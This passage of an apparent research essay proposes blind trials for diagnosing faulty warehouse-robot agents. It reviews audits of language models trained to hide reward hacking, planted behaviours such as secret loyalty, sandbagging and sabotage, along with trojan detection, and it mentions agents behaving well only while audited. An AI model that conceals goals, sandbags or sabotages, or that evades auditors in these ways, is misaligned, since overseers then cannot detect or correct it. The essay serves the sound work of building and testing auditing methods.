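The investigators develop their method on agents whose faults they know, and the trial uses agents trained from other seeds. Some trial agents should also come from a different environment, such as a grid world with lava, to show whether the method is tuned to wet floors. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, also kept its test data separate from its development data. Teams submitted software to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, and the organisers ran it without an internet connection on models the teams had never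 seen (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The organisers built 19,264 models, including about 1,900 reinforcement-learning agents, and put trojans in about half of the models. Most rounds had a training set, a test set and a holdout set, in case teams learned about the test set by submitting repeatedly.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest version of the trial has only agents A and B, and one coin toss decides which of the two the investigators receive from each matched pair. With 20 agents, the probability that someone who guesses gets at least 15 right is

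$$P(X\ge 15)=\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.021,$$

or about 2.1%. For 14 or more it is 5.8%, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. It's a low bar, however. With 15 right out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the method's true accuracy runs from about 51% to 91%. A method that is right 75% of the time would pass only about 62% of such trials, while one that is right 90% of the time would pass about 99%.

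The pass mark also assumes a single attempt. If the investigators try five unrelated methods on the same agents and report the best, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 10%, so they should name their main method beforehand.

Investigators should be able to answer "undetermined", because there may not be enough evidence to diagnose some agents at a given level of access. The calculation then uses only the agents they diagnose. If they diagnose 12 and get 11 right, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is 13/4,096, or 0.3%. The referee should also report how many agents the investigators left undetermined, since a method that works on only two agents in 20 has little use.

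Overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the coin tosses produce ten agents of each type, and the investigators answer as follows.

| True fault | Answered "objective" | Answered "model" |
|---|---|---|
| Objective error | 10 | 0 |
| Model error | 5 | 5 |

They pass with 15 right answers, although they recognised only half of the model errors. If nine out of ten faulty agents outside the trial had model errors, the same method would be right 55% of the time. When it answered "objective", it would be right only 18% of the time, because misdiagnosed model errors would outnumber the few real objective errors. The referee should therefore report accuracy separately for each fault and could require, say, at least 80% on both.

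### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the investigators wrongly say that agent A has a model error. Its owners record 1,000 more trips over wet floors, which break about 500 parcels, and retrain the world model. The model already predicted breakages correctly, so the robot keeps breaking parcels as often as before, and the owners can at least see that the repair has failed.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the investigators say that agent B has an objective error, its owners may raise the penalty until the harm stops. Agent B puts the probability of breakage on wet floors at 0.1, so a penalty of 50 lowers its value for the short route to 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5, and it takes the long route in every layout. Judged by the harm counter, the fix is a complete success. But suppose agent B then meets a dry ramp where it correctly predicts a 5% chance of breakage. The ramp is really worth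 9.5, but with the new penalty agent B values it at 7.5 and takes a detour worth 8, losing 1.5 points per trip. If agent B had put the probability of breakage on wet floors at 0, no penalty would have changed its route.

The scoring can reflect how much harm each mistake does. For example, a correct answer could earn 1 point and "undetermined" 0, while a wrong "model" loses 1 point and a wrong "objective" loses 3. An investigator who assigns probability *q* to an objective error and 1 − *q* to a model error expects *q* − 3(1 − *q*) points for answering "objective", which is positive only when *q* is above 0.75. The expected score for "model" is positive only when *q* is below 0.5, so "undetermined" is the best answer between those values. A different scoring would suit a warehouse in which broken parcels are dangerous and detours do little harm.

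### Blind audits of language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. They then ran an auditing game, in which teams that hadn't been told the objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

People can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for inspecting its internals. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the auditing agents and acknowledged that the results might therefore be unrepresentative. Separate development agents are meant to prevent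 this problem.

*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The training methods mattered about as much. The success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% for the hardest, averaged over tools.

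Tools that gave access to the models' internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on those with the stronger training against confessing. Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. A blind trial on robots should likewise test the whole procedure, including the person or program that interprets the probe.

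Two audits that also included harmless models had very different results. In one, Taylor and colleagues gave auditors three harmless models and two that were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities in tests. To win, the auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each harmless model, with evidence that the referee found clear enough. After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full abilities, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so a repair that worked did not identify the fault, as was also true of agent B's higher penalty.

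In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. A human auditor, working with an automated one, classified all five correctly within two hours. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because coin tosses would do the same 3.1% of the time and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The automated auditor's overall report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The human found the other two by reading individual transcripts, because averaging over about 2,100 conversations had hidden the evidence. Investigators of a robot should similarly examine single trips as well as harm rates.

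The proposed trial can use the same sealed answers, harmless decoys, time limits and stated probabilities as the language-model audits, but the audits' success rates don't carry over because the tasks differ. The language-model auditors had to find out whether something was wrong or what it was, and in *AuditBench* the investigator could make ten guesses. In the warehouse, the investigators can already see the broken parcels and only have to choose between a few explanations. However, they can't ask the robot why it took the short route. None of the audits tested whether an auditor can tell a wrong objective from a wrong prediction.

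### Can planted faults stand in for natural ones?

A planted fault may be easy to find because of how the builders planted it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, made by training seven language models further on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. They compared each organism's internal activations with the original model's on the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated web text. The average difference indicated the subject of the training.

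An AI investigator that could see these differences identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only chat. Ordinary, broad chat training left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting, and mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced them. When the mix contained equal amounts of unrelated text and original training data, the investigators generally failed. Mixing also weakened the planted facts in some models, so builders who use this remedy need to remeasure the fault afterwards.

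The robots could carry similar traces. For instance, new reward heads trained only on wet floors might produce unusual outputs everywhere. Mixing ordinary trips into every stage of training should help, and the builders can check for traces before the trial. They would train a simple classifier to tell agents A and B apart using their weights and their activations on dry floors without parcels, where neither fault should matter. If its accuracy is much better than 50% on agents from new seeds, investigators could pass the trial without diagnosing anything. Accuracy near 50% is only partly reassuring, because another classifier might find a trace that this one missed. Traces are a weaker objection to tests that replace one part of the agent, because those tests depend on whether the agent's choice changes.

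Investigators may also learn the builders' habits. In one round of TrojAI's image tests, a team's detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models in later rounds, so this problem can be partly overcome. For the robots, the referee could recruit several groups of builders without telling the investigators who they are or how they plant faults. One group might relabel outcomes and another withhold them. The investigators would develop their method on agents from some groups and be tested only on agents from the others, and the referee would report the results for each group.

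Results from small games may also not carry over to larger agents. Reese and colleagues found that detectors based on statistics of a model's weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. A diagnosis that succeeds in a small grid warehouse may likewise fail on larger agents, and a small robot can't be used to test what happens when an agent recognises an audit and behaves well until it ends. Small trials are still useful because they can rule out methods with few resources, and builders can verify the answers in a small simulator. They could then repeat the trial with larger agents and more complex environments to see whether accuracy falls. If it does, there is little reason to trust the method on agents larger than those tested.

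The most direct check uses faults that nobody planted. TrojAI's organisers found "natural" trojans in models that no one had tampered with, caused by misleading shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Builders could train ordinary robots on data with realistic gaps and keep those that break parcels. If one robot in 20 does, they need to train about 400 to get 20 cases. The referee then has to establish each fault without relying on the method under test. For example, the referee could run the full replacement test in the exact simulator while the investigators use only behaviour or probes. This trial can't validate the replacement test itself, so that test still has to be checked on planted faults. Some cases will also stay unclear. If the referee can settle only 12 of the 20, those are probably the easier ones, and the method's accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on natural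 faults in general.
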